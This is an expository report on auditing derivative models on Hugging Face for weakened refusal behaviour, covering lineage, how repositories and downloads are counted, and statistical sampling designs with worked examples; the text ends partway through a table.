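# Auditing Derivative Models on Public Model Hubs: Sampling, Lineage and the Limits of What Audits Show

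## Model hubs, derivative models and what an audit tries to find out

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish trained AI models and download those published by others. The largest is run by Hugging Face, an American company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the primary global platform for sharing such models since 2019. Much of what people upload there is derivative, meaning that they downloaded a model released by someone else, such as a company or university, changed it, and published the modified copy under a new name. Some derivatives comply with requests that the original model refuses, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. An audit tests a sample of derivatives to estimate how many do this.

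### Open weights and what a hub holds

Derivatives exist because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. Developers who keep the weights private offer the model only through a chatbot or a connection to their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and correct the model later. Developers who release open weights give up that control, because anyone who downloads the file can run the model on a private machine and alter it, and nobody can recall the copy.

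"Open weights" is also a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An auditor can therefore usually inspect a model's weights but not see what data it was trained on.

Any member of Hugging Face can publish a model, and people can download most models without an account, according to a French news article, Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Irene Solaiman, the company's head of public policy, concedes in the article that the platform is bound to be permissive towards its contributors, even if that lets in some troublemakers. The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, and Nvidia's chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging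 Face* (Huang, 2026) that the platform would stay open to every model builder.

Members publish repositories, each of which is a single page with its files. A repository may hold one model, several versions of a model, or an unchanged copy of someone else's model, so the number of repositories is only a rough estimate of the number of models.

Two kinds of description accompany the weights. The metadata is a short structured record that software can read. It gives the number of downloads and likes, the creation date, the task, often the licence and, where the uploader has filled it in, a tag that names the parent model and the kind of change. The model card is a prose document where the uploader can explain what the model is for, how well it performs and what risks it carries. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the metadata for every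 public model on the hub and found a card for 67.04% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found no card for more than half of all models, so these shares are uncertain. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the uploader's software wrote at least part of the text.

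### Five ways to make a derivative

A derivative's base model is the model it was made from. If there are several steps between the two, the derivative's immediate source is called its parent. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) traces one chain that starts with a Llama model from Meta, continues with a copy by Unsloth, an account that republishes well-known models in convenient forms, and ends with a third party's fine-tune of that copy.

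People make derivative models in five ways. The counts in the table come from Rahman and colleagues' inventory of Hugging Face on 30 June 2025.

| Kind of derivative | What its maker does | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data, which shifts its weights | 115,211 |
| Quantized copy | Stores the weights at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs on smaller machines | 98,143 |
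| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra layers that work on top of the base, and leaves the base's own weights alone | 79,254 |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models into one | 13,028 |
| Weight edit | Changes selected weights directly, without further training | no separate count |

That makes 305,636 derivatives, about 38% of them fine-tunes and 32% quantized copies. The true numbers were certainly higher, because Rahman and colleagues could classify a model only if its metadata, web page or card indicated its origin. They classified 334,020 of the hub's more than 1.8 million models, including base models. The last row is empty because Hugging Face's metadata has categories for the other four kinds but none for weight edits, so an edited model has to appear under one of the other labels or without a label.

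The differences between these kinds of model affect how they can be tested. An adapter's repository may contain only the extra layers, in which case the tester must also find and download the right base model. A merge has several parents, so there is no single model to compare it with. Fine-tuning is normally meant to change behaviour, but the maker of a quantized copy usually hopes to preserve it, so a large change there would surprise both the maker and the auditor.

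The mix of derivative models also varies by field. Horwitz and colleagues found that quantization was common among language models but nearly absent among vision models (fewer than 0.15%), and that merging was about 35 times more common in language than in vision. Audits of refusal deal mostly with language models, so auditors encounter both quantized and merged models.

### A family tree: IBM's Granite 3.1

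Laufer and colleagues build family trees by linking each derivative to its parent. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM developed and released on the hub. It contains IBM's model and 146 derivatives, many of them made by open-source developers who had no part in the original.

Eighteen of the derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, descend directly from IBM's model. The quantized copies and three of the fine-tunes have no descendants. The other 128 models in the tree all descend from the remaining two fine-tunes, one of which has far more descendants than the other. The family spanned five generations at the time of the snapshot, and any developer could have added a sixth afterward.

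About seven-eighths of the Granite derivatives descend from IBM's model through one of two fine-tunes. If the larger of the two refused less than it should, its descendants could have inherited the fault. A tester who looked only at IBM's model and its direct children would have covered 18 of the 146 derivatives. The family tree also depends on uploaders naming the parent model. If the uploader of the larger fine-tune had left the parent field blank, as most uploaders on the hub do, the whole branch would have been missing from the tree.

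Laufer and colleagues report that adapters and quantized copies are far less likely than fine-tunes to have other models derived from them, so long lineages seem to run mainly through fine-tunes. A merged model has two or more parents, so it joins separate branches and the lineage is no longer a tree. Merges are much rarer than the other kinds of derivative, and Laufer and colleagues left them out when they measured how similar related models are.

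### The size of the hub and its long tail

Hugging Face now holds more than 3 million public models, according to the company's own survey of 30 November 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), repeats the figure, along with counts of 1 million datasets and 1.5 million hosted applications. The analysis Laufer and colleagues published in August 2025 covered all 1.86 million models then public on the hub, so it leaves out more than a third of today's models.

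Growth on this scale is fairly recent. According to AI World, a site that follows the industry, the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, and the second million took 335. Rahman and colleagues counted 80,703 new models in the three weeks from 25 June to 15 July 2025, about 3,800 a day.

A single model family can have too many derivatives to test them all. One example is Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its summer 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By the November survey, the total had passed 170,000. A team testing 100 models a day could not keep up with the new Qwen derivatives.

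Most of these models have hardly any users. People download a small number of models constantly, while a great many others form a long tail with few downloads each. According to a summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 figures in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime. Nobody is likely to have reviewed a model that forty people have downloaded, so an auditor who wants to know how it behaves will probably have to run it.

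### Safety training, and a measure of its loss

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, but this stage does not teach it to refuse requests reliably. Developers who intend a model for the public therefore give it safety training, which uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to train it until it refuses to help with serious harm but still helps with ordinary requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, not in a separate filter, so a person who changes those weights for another purpose may also change what the model refuses.

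Modifying a model often weakens its refusals by accident. A firm might fine-tune a model on its customer correspondence and end up with one that refuses less than before, without having intended the change or checked for it. The rounding in a quantized copy can also have some effect, as can merging with a model that never had safety training.

Other uploaders weaken the refusals on purpose, and many of them call the result "uncensored". Broadly, an uncensored model is one that lacks safety training or has had it weakened, but studies differ on which models count, and the label in a model's name doesn't measure how the model behaves.

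The usual measurement is the harmful compliance rate, the fraction of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If an auditor puts *n* such requests to a model and it answers *a* of them, then

*H* = *a* / *n*.

For a derivative, the more informative quantity is the difference from its base, *H*(derivative) − *H*(base), measured using the same requests, settings and rule for what counts as an answer.

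In an invented case, an auditor sends the same 200 harmful requests to a base model and its derivative. The base answers 12 (6%) and the derivative answers 90 (45%), a difference of 39 percentage points. The derivative answers 80 requests that the base refused and refuses 2 that the base answered, so nearly all the changes are in one direction. If the 200 requests are a random sample of harmful requests in general, the derivative's 45% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. That is precise enough to establish a change of this size, but too coarse to detect the slight drift one might expect from a quantized copy.

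An auditor needs both the derivative's rate, *H*, and its difference from the parent's rate. A rate of 45% could result from the maker's changes, or the parent could already have been at 44%, and only the comparison separates the two. The difference can also mislead, because it depends on which ancestor the auditor picks. Developers often release both a raw model from the first stage of training and a version with safety training added, which may count as a fine-tune of the raw one. Somebody who fine-tunes the raw version starts from a model with no safety training to lose, so the derivative may answer nearly everything and still differ little from its base. *H* is more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, and the difference for judging what the last change did.

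An audit's results also depend on how the auditors score replies that neither refuse nor help. A model damaged by heavy quantization may respond to a harmful request with nonsense, and two auditors who score such replies differently will report different rates for the same files.

### The four steps of an audit

To describe the hub as a whole, an auditor lists the derivatives, chooses some, tests them and generalises to the rest.

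Auditors normally list models by requesting the hub's records through its programming interface. Laufer and colleagues had to retrieve all 1.86 million models in batches of at most 1,000. The list can be wrong from the start, because a derivative looks like an original model if its uploader named no parent, and derivatives shared elsewhere are missing.

The auditor then chooses which of the listed models to test, since testing all of them is impractical. However large the hub is, a random sample of a thousand models would be enough to estimate the share of unsafe ones to within about three percentage points. But if the auditor picks the most popular models, or those with suggestive names, the results apply only to models of that kind.

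To test the chosen models, the auditor downloads each one, gets it running, sends the harmful requests to it and to its base model, and scores the replies. If the auditor sets a model up wrongly, for example by using the wrong conversation format, it may refuse more or fewer requests than it would for an ordinary user, and the score will reflect the set-up.

The last step is to generalize from the tested models to the untested ones. An auditor who finds that a tenth of the sampled derivatives are unsafe might wrongly report that a tenth of the hub's use is unsafe, when the unsafe models could account for almost none of the downloads or for most of them.

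## What is being counted: repositories, distinct models and downloads

An auditor who reports that a tenth of derivatives are unsafe has already decided what counts as one derivative. Most auditors count repositories because Hugging Face lists those, even though repositories and models don't match one to one. An auditor who weights the result by downloads also relies on Hugging Face's rules for counting a download, which differ from what most people would mean by the word.

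### Repositories, sets of weights and families

Software can count repositories exactly. A set of weights is distinct if it differs from every other set on the hub, so an exact copy does not add to the total. A family includes all models descended from one base model or, in looser usage, from any model in a developer's series, such as Qwen.

Quantized copies are hard to classify in this scheme. Quantization rounds the weights, so a fine-tune and its ten quantized copies are strictly eleven different sets of weights. But the copies involved no new training, so someone measuring how often people alter a model's behaviour would count all eleven as one model. The table shows three invented cases counted both ways.

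| Case | Repositories | Sets of weights, strictly | Sets of weights, quantized copies folded in | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune and ten quantized copies, each on its own page | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| A fine-tune on one page and its ten quantized copies together on another | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| A fine-tune and an exact copy under a new name | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of what to count can change an audit's headline figure. Suppose that a hub holds 100 fine-tunes of four base models and that ten of the fine-tunes are unsafe. The model-weighted share, which counts each model once, is 10%. Another account then publishes ten quantized copies of each unsafe fine-tune, each in its own repository, and nobody copies the safe ones. If the copies behave like their sources, 110 of the hub's 200 repositories are unsafe, or 55%. If the account had instead put all ten copies of each fine-tune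 in a single repository, the figure would be 20 of 110, or 18%. If each of the four families has at least one unsafe member, an auditor could also truthfully write that 100% of families are affected.

Which figure to use depends on the question. Counting copies as one model works well for estimating how many people have made unsafe models, but less well for studying behaviour. Rounding a model's weights can change what it refuses, so an auditor who tests only the source is assuming that the copies behave the same way.

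Counting files instead of repository pages still doesn't give the number of distinct models. Developers often split a large model across several files. A repository may also hold the same weights in several formats or levels of precision, or an adapter packaged with its base. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, studied 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or cards suggested that somebody had weakened a language model's safety training. He treated each repository as one model because he found no feasible way to separate the models inside it, and judged from inspection that this made little difference to his findings. This approach does not account for one model spread over many repositories.

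That problem is large in practice. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models with deliberately altered safety behaviour and used a language model to sort the results. It found 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges from January 2024 to March 2026. That is 12,182 repositories, but only 4,018, about a third as many, if the compressed copies are not counted separately. Even the lower number probably overstates the count of distinct models, because 10a Labs counted repositories, and two "originals" could hold the same weights.

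The copies are also unevenly spread. The average original has 2.4 copies, but one producer's 192 originals have about 1,800, or more than nine each, while everyone else's average about two. A count of repositories therefore gives extra weight to the producers whose models are repackaged most. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from the hub along with its 936 copies. That alone would lower a new count of repositories by 936, but the number of distinct originals may hardly have changed, because repackagers mostly copy from other people's pages.

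The size of a model family also depends on which models are counted as members. In Hugging Face's spring survey, Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag counts. An auditor who adds up the family totals will also count a merge of a Qwen model and a Llama model twice.

### Finding the copies

To count distinct sets of weights, an auditor has to recognise duplicates. The method that takes the least work is hashing, which computes a short fingerprint from a file's bytes. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and files that differ by even one byte almost certainly have different ones.

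*ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models more compactly, checked all the model files on Hugging Face and found that about 1.18 million of 5.6 million, or 21%, were exact duplicates. More than 500,000 repositories, roughly a third of the hub at the time, held at least one duplicate file, often because a user had uploaded somebody else's files unchanged. Not all of these repositories are full copies, because a repository can share one file with another and differ in the rest.

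Hashing detects exact copies uploaded under new names but is nearly useless for detecting quantized copies. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a format that packs a model for use on ordinary computers. Of the 100 most popular language models in the sample, 61 had packages from at least two independent publishers. *EvoCache* then grouped packages that different publishers had made from the same model at the same quantization setting. In 724 of the 738 groups (98.1%), the publishers' packages shared no byte-identical file.

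Two people who quantize the same model can easily produce different files. They may have used different versions of the software, and a GGUF file also contains descriptive text, so changing one word of it changes the file's hash. A count based on hashes would treat each of these files as a new model. *EvoCache* could group them only because the publishers had named the source model, and a copy with no declared source would have stayed outside the groups.

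The count left after removing exact duplicates is therefore an upper limit on the number of distinct models. For popular models, which attract the most repackagers, it is probably well above the true number. Models with two or more publishers accounted for 74.8% of downloads among the relevant repositories in the *EvoCache* sample.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's documentation page *Models Download Stats* describes how the company counts downloads, and a June 2026 summary on its forum matches that description. Hugging Face counts on its own servers, recording a download each time software requests one of certain files in a repository, which it calls query files. It ignores requests for other files to avoid recording several downloads when a user fetches one model in several parts.

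The default query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. Some software libraries use other files. For models made with Nvidia's NeMo library, for example, Hugging Face counts requests for any file ending in .nemo. It counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as the file's size or whether it has changed. A program that checks each morning whether its stored copy is up to date could therefore add a download a day without transferring any weights.

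Hugging Face makes an exception for GGUF files and counts every one downloaded, since each normally contains everything needed to run the model. Somebody who clones a repository of ten quantized GGUF files therefore adds ten downloads. The company acknowledges the overcount but expects it to be small, because most people download a single file.

The rules can also produce a count of zero for a model that people use. According to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, software set to fetch only the weights may skip config.json, and Hugging Face then records no download. The answer suggests getting the library's counting rule changed or publishing a GGUF version, which is counted automatically.

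Hugging Face publishes two download counts for each repository, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. Its API returns the 30-day count as "downloads", which has misled people. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, an academic who recorded this count every night asked how it could fall from one day to the next. The answer was that it covers a moving window and that the all-time count is a separate field.

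The all-time figure can fall as well. In June 2026 a developer reported in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that the count for one Qwen model had dropped from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904 in five days, a loss of 8.6%. Over the same days, the count fell 3.6% for a second Qwen model and 10.4% for a DeepSeek model. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it, but did not give the cause. Estimating daily downloads by subtracting each day's total from the next day's would have produced negative numbers for that week.

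Both totals cover the whole repository. If a repository offers a model at ten levels of precision, its count combines all ten, and an outsider can't tell which ones people downloaded. Each copy has its own count only if it is in a separate repository. Repackaging can therefore split one model's downloads among many repositories, and an auditor who ranks repositories by downloads may find none of them near the top.

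Hugging Face counts every request to a model's query file as a download, so repeated requests from one person raise the total. For datasets, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a service that gives organisations on a paid plan a fuller record of their own repositories, but auditors studying other people's models have to work from the public totals.

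### What the totals leave out and what inflates them

A single download can represent a lot of use. Someone who runs a model on a laptop every day for a year may add only one download to the count. A cloud company that stores the weights on its own servers and offers the model to thousands of customers may also add only one.

Automated requests, by contrast, inflate download counts. A developer who rents a fresh cloud machine for every job may download the same model each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small, outdated Meta model. Hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. This kind of traffic inflates the counts of small models most. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400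 billion, in part because automated tests load small models more often.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion in total. In a March 2025 snapshot of the public figures, which accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, the highest all-time count for a single repository is 2.17 billion. That raw count is about as large as the corrected total for all 851,000 models. The snapshot includes no explanation for the figure, but that many requests seem unlikely to reflect separate decisions to use a model.

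For some of their charts, Longpre and colleagues also counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation, because they reasoned that later traffic comes increasingly from old software. This filter would be harder to defend in an audit of derivatives, since the auditor would want to know about an unsafe model that people still download after two years.

Hugging Face's download counts exclude downloads from other hubs and services. Sokhansanj considered Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub and judged them far less widely used for language models. His list omitted Ollama, a program with its own library of downloadable models. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models and found that 43% mentioned Ollama in their introductory notes, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A mention is weak evidence of how people obtain a model,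 but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Hugging Face's totals leave out a substantial part of these models' distribution.

Download counts miss use through cloud hosting, but this gap is probably smaller for uncensored models than for ordinary ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosted models, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025. People who want such a model apparently have to download it in most cases, which leaves a record.

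In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a Hugging Face researcher writing as yjernite lists further sources of error, including virtual machines that change their internet addresses and suspected spam that the company may remove long after the event. He advises treating the counts as a noisy variable and allowing for the noise when reporting results. Hugging Face also warns researchers elsewhere that the counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons.

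Auditors also have to decide whether to credit a download of a quantized copy of a fine-tune to the copy, the fine-tune or the original base model. Longpre and colleagues regard crediting the copy and crediting the base as equally valid, and credit the base in some analyses. The choice affects many downloads. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

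### A few accounts hold most of the downloads

In Sokhansanj's set, 1,303 accounts published the 8,608 repositories, which had 43.1 million tracked downloads by September 2025. The distribution is very uneven.

| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of tracked downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

The top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories. One account hosted 1,593 of them (18.5%) and had 21.5% of the downloads. The same account is the largest repackager in the 10a Labs count, where it published 36% of the compressed copies. It therefore probably has the most repositories more because it converts other people's models into convenient formats than because it weakens safety training itself.

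The article's abstract gives one of these figures differently, attributing over 60% of downloads to the "top 5%" of providers and nearly 86% to the top 20. Five percent of 1,303 accounts is about 65, and the top 65 can't have a smaller share than the top 20. The body of the article gives 60.6% for the top five accounts, so the percent sign in the abstract looks like a mistake. Quoting the abstract as written would make the market seem far less concentrated than the body of the article reports.

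All these figures are shares of tracked downloads. Sokhansanj could not obtain a count for 837 repositories (9.7%) because Hugging Face hides or does not track their downloads. If those repositories averaged as many downloads as the others, about 5,500 each, the top 20 accounts' share would fall from 85.8% to about 77% if those accounts owned none of them, and rise to about 87% if they owned all of them. Downloads would still be concentrated in either case, but might not be if the uncounted repositories are much more popular than the rest.

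Downloads on Hugging Face are highly concentrated. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a post by members of the site, 50 organisations and individuals account for 80.22% of all downloads on the hub. Longpre and colleagues report that 2,875 models, assembled by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Ghosh and colleagues attribute that share to the 200 most-downloaded models, which appears to be a misreading.

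The download-weighted share, the fraction of downloads that go to unsafe derivatives, will therefore depend heavily on a small number of accounts, and an auditor has to allow for that when drawing a sample. Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million that one ordinary Qwen model had at the same date.

### Do downloads stand for use?

An auditor who weights models by downloads assumes that downloads reflect use, and the errors above are reason to doubt that. Lambert and Brand agree that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, and that one download can serve a large private installation. But they reply that all the other usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends.

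Their main independent evidence is from OpenRouter, which gave them each month's ten most-used open models, ranked by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed. They also counted derivatives, assuming that people build on the models they use. Chinese models overtook American ones in all three sources. The Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, and the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025.

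Lambert and Brand give no correlation coefficient for the claim, and their own figures for individual developers fit it less well. Meta's models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen's, but from August 2025 Meta had no share of the OpenRouter tokens, meaning none of its models made the monthly top ten. DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens in January 2026 with about 128 million downloads. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 reached 27.2% of the tokens by January without a matching rise in downloads. Part of the mismatch arises because cumulative downloads include those of models that people have stopped using. OpenRouter is also an imperfect check. Longpre and colleagues found that its range of models and its user base were too limited, and that it was biased towards models that lack a service of their own.

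The reply therefore works for broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but gives weaker support for ranking individual models. It barely applies to the derivatives that an audit would test, because Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent releases by established developers. A fine-tune with 300 downloads would never appear in OpenRouter's top ten, so nobody can use those data to check whether its downloads reflect any use.

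Lambert and Brand counted as derivatives only models that named a tracked model as their base and had more than five lifetime downloads. They left out copies repackaged in GGUF or in MLX, a format for Apple computers. People repackage small, popular models so often that the copies would have outnumbered the fine-tunes and exaggerated how often people develop new models from the small ones. Excluding the copies makes sense for measuring how much new work people build on a model, but it would be a mistake in a study of exposure, because people with ordinary computers often run repackaged copies.

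Likes, which users give by clicking a button on a model's page, are another measure of popularity, and automated tests don't inflate them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared likes with 30-day downloads across 66,909 models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.36, a moderate association on the paper's scale. A list of the thousand most-liked models would therefore differ considerably from a list of the thousand most-downloaded.

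The figure applies to a small and unusual part of the hub. Wu and colleagues started from 2,669,500 repositories and removed those less than 180 days old and those smaller than 300 mebibytes, which probably excluded many adapters. They then required at least two likes, which eliminated 93% of the remaining 967,002. Most derivatives have no likes to rank. The study also compares likes from a model's whole lifetime with downloads from a single month, so a model that was popular in 2023 can rank high on likes and low on downloads even if both counts are accurate.

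## Choosing which derivatives to test

If an audit team has time to test only 300 of the 100,000 derivatives on its list, the claims it can make afterwards depend on how it picks the 300. Two teams could audit the same hub without making any testing mistakes, and one could report that 10% of the derivatives it tested were unsafe while the other reported 47%, because they selected derivatives in different ways.

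### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list from which a team draws the models it will test. A random sample represents only its frame, so every filter that shortens the list also narrows the claims the audit can support. Before comparing likes with downloads, Wu and colleagues applied filters that left only 2.5% of the hub. Excluding recent uploads made sense for a study of popularity, since new models have had no time to become popular, but an audit that used the same list would miss every recent derivative.

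Download thresholds can exclude an even larger share of models. *PTMPicker* (2025), which presents a tool that helps programmers choose a model, collected 543,949 models and kept the 253,561 that had a model card. For its evaluation, it then required 2,000 downloads in the previous month, which left 5,069 models, less than 1% of the original list.

An auditor can also miss models without filtering any out, because some derivatives never appear in the hub's records. The designs below all take the sampling frame as given.

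### An invented hub

Sampling methods are easiest to compare on a hub where the right answer is already known. The invented hub in the table has 100,000 derivatives in three groups, and all models within a group have the same number of downloads. A model counts as unsafe if its harmful compliance rate is above a limit the auditor set beforehand.

| Group | Models | Share of downloads | Share of models unsafe | Unsafe models |
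|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 100 | 60% | 10% | 10 |
| Middle | 9,900 | 30% | 20% | 1,980 |
| Tail | 90,000 | 10% | 50% | 45,000 |

In total, 46,990 models are unsafe, so the model-weighted share is 47%. The download-weighted share is 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 17%.

The two shares differ because unsafe models are more common in the tail than in the head. If the same fraction of every group were unsafe, the shares would be equal, and the choice of design would affect only the precision of the result. An auditor can't know beforehand whether unsafe models are spread this evenly on a real hub, and finding out is one reason to sample.

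### Testing the most downloaded models

The simplest design is to sort the list by downloads and test from the top. On the invented hub, an auditor who tests the top 100 finds 10 unsafe models, or 10%. This figure has no sampling error because the auditor has tested every model in the head. No other design is better for checking whether the best-known derivatives are safe.

The auditor learns much less from this result about the rest of the hub. Unsafe models in the head receive 6% of all downloads, so the download-weighted share of unsafe models is at least 6%. Another 40% of downloads go to models the auditor did not test, so that share could be as high as 46%. The model-weighted share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 99.91%.

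Researchers sometimes describe a list of popular models as representative. *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026), a dataset of code examples for model cards, draws on the 20,545 most-downloaded of 262,670 models, on the grounds that popular models are more likely to be in real projects and so make a "more representative sample". That is a sensible way to find code that people use. In an audit, calling such a list representative would mislead, because it contains too few obscure models to represent models in general and leaves out their share of downloads.

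### Drawing in proportion to downloads

An auditor who wants the download-weighted share can draw models at random with probability proportional to their downloads. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a lesson in survey statistics, illustrates the method with a firm of ten divisions and 15,650 employees. Each division gets one number per employee, and a random number from 1 to 15,650 selects the division that holds it. On a model hub, each model would get one number per download, and the auditor would test the model whose number is drawn. The draws are with replacement, so the same model can come up more than once.

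Let *N* be the number of models on the hub and *n* the number of draws. On any one draw, model *i* has the chance *pᵢ* of selection, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the model is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If *pᵢ* is the model's share of all downloads, the plain mean of the results estimates the download-weighted share:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ*,

where Σ means adding up over the *n* draws. The formula works because the chance that a draw lands on an unsafe model equals the fraction of downloads that go to unsafe models. With 300 draws on the invented hub, *D* is 17% on average, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. (This margin and the later ones are for 95% confidence.)

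The plain mean would be a poor estimate of the model-weighted share, because popular models come up too often. Penn State's example is a survey of job openings that gives large firms a better chance of selection. Large firms have more openings, so the average in the sample is too high. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz corrected for this by dividing each result by its chance of selection. Their estimator gives a total, and dividing it by *N* gives the model-weighted share:

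*M* = (1/(*Nn*)) Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*.

A model that is half as likely to be drawn as another gets twice the weight when it is drawn, so on average every model has equal influence. The next table shows how this works for 300 draws from the invented hub.

| Group | Expected draws | Expected unsafe draws | Points each unsafe draw adds to *M* | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 180 | 18 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
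| Middle | 90 | 18 | 0.11 | 1.98 |
| Tail | 30 | 15 | 3 | 45 |

The total of 47 points is correct, but 45 of them depend on about 30 draws from the tail. If 18 of those draws were unsafe instead of 15, *M* would rise to 56%. Its margin of error is about 22 points, so after 300 tests, the auditor would know only that the model-weighted share is probably between 25% and 69%.

According to Penn State's lesson, drawing in proportion to size works well when the quantity of interest is roughly proportional to size, and there is no reason to do it when the two are unrelated. Drawing in proportion to downloads therefore suits an estimate of how many downloads go to unsafe models, which depends heavily on how popular those models are. But a count of unsafe models includes each one once regardless of its popularity, so concentrating the draws on popular models wastes most of them.

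The 300 draws would also include only about 200 different models. Each head model has an 84% chance of being drawn at least once, so the 180 draws from the head would cover about 84 models. An auditor can run a model that is drawn repeatedly once and reuse the result.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced another estimator in 1952. It counts each distinct model once and divides its result by the probability that the model is drawn at least once, which is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ for draws with replacement. The estimator also works for draws without replacement. In Penn State's worked example, with three farms and two draws, both estimators average to the true wheat harvest of 42 over all possible samples. The variance is 34.67 for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator and 146.46 for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, but the lesson doesn't include a general rule for choosing between them. On the invented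 hub, the choice would hardly matter for *M*, because the two corrections are almost identical for the rarely drawn models in the tail.

Neither correction can account for models that had no chance of selection. Of the 253,561 models with cards in the *PTMPicker* collection, 87,022 (about a third) had no downloads in the previous month. An auditor sampling in proportion to monthly downloads could never pick one of these. This doesn't affect *D*, since models without downloads add nothing to it, but *M* would leave out every unsafe model among them. To include them, the auditor could add one to every download count before sampling, or sample the models with zero downloads separately.

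Errors in the download counts also affect the two estimates differently. The auditor wants to know about use, but *D* is an estimate about recorded downloads, so automated traffic distorts it. For *M*, the counts only set the selection probabilities, so they can measure use poorly without biasing *M*, as long as the auditor divides by the probabilities used in the draws.

### Drawing uniformly

If every model has the same chance of being drawn, 1/*N*, then *M* is a plain mean. On the invented hub, 300 uniform draws give 47% on average, with a margin of about 6 points. This is the natural design for measuring how often people who publish derivatives publish unsafe ones.

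About 270 of the 300 draws fall in the tail and 30 in the middle. Roughly three samples in four contain no head model, so most auditors using this design would test none of the models behind 60% of the downloads.

Weighting each result by the model's share of downloads gives an unbiased estimate of the download-weighted share, but a single unsafe head model in the sample would add 200 percentage points to it. About 97% of samples contain no such model, and their estimates average around 11%. The long-run average is 17% only because occasional estimates above 200% offset the many low ones. Dividing instead by the total downloads of the sampled models keeps the estimate below 100%, but in the three out of four samples without a head model, it would centre on about 27%.

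### Drawing within strata

Both shares are within reach of a single sample if the auditor divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of models uniformly from each. Suppose that the auditor uses the head, middle and tail as strata and tests 100 models in each. If *h*, *m* and *t* are the fractions found unsafe in the three groups, then

model-weighted share = 0.001*h* + 0.099*m* + 0.9*t*

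download-weighted share = 0.6*h* + 0.3*m* + 0.1*t*.

The upper formula weights each group by its share of the models, and the lower one by its share of the downloads. The margins of error compare as follows.

| Design, 300 tests | Download-weighted share (true value 17%) | Model-weighted share (true value 47%) |
|---|---|---|
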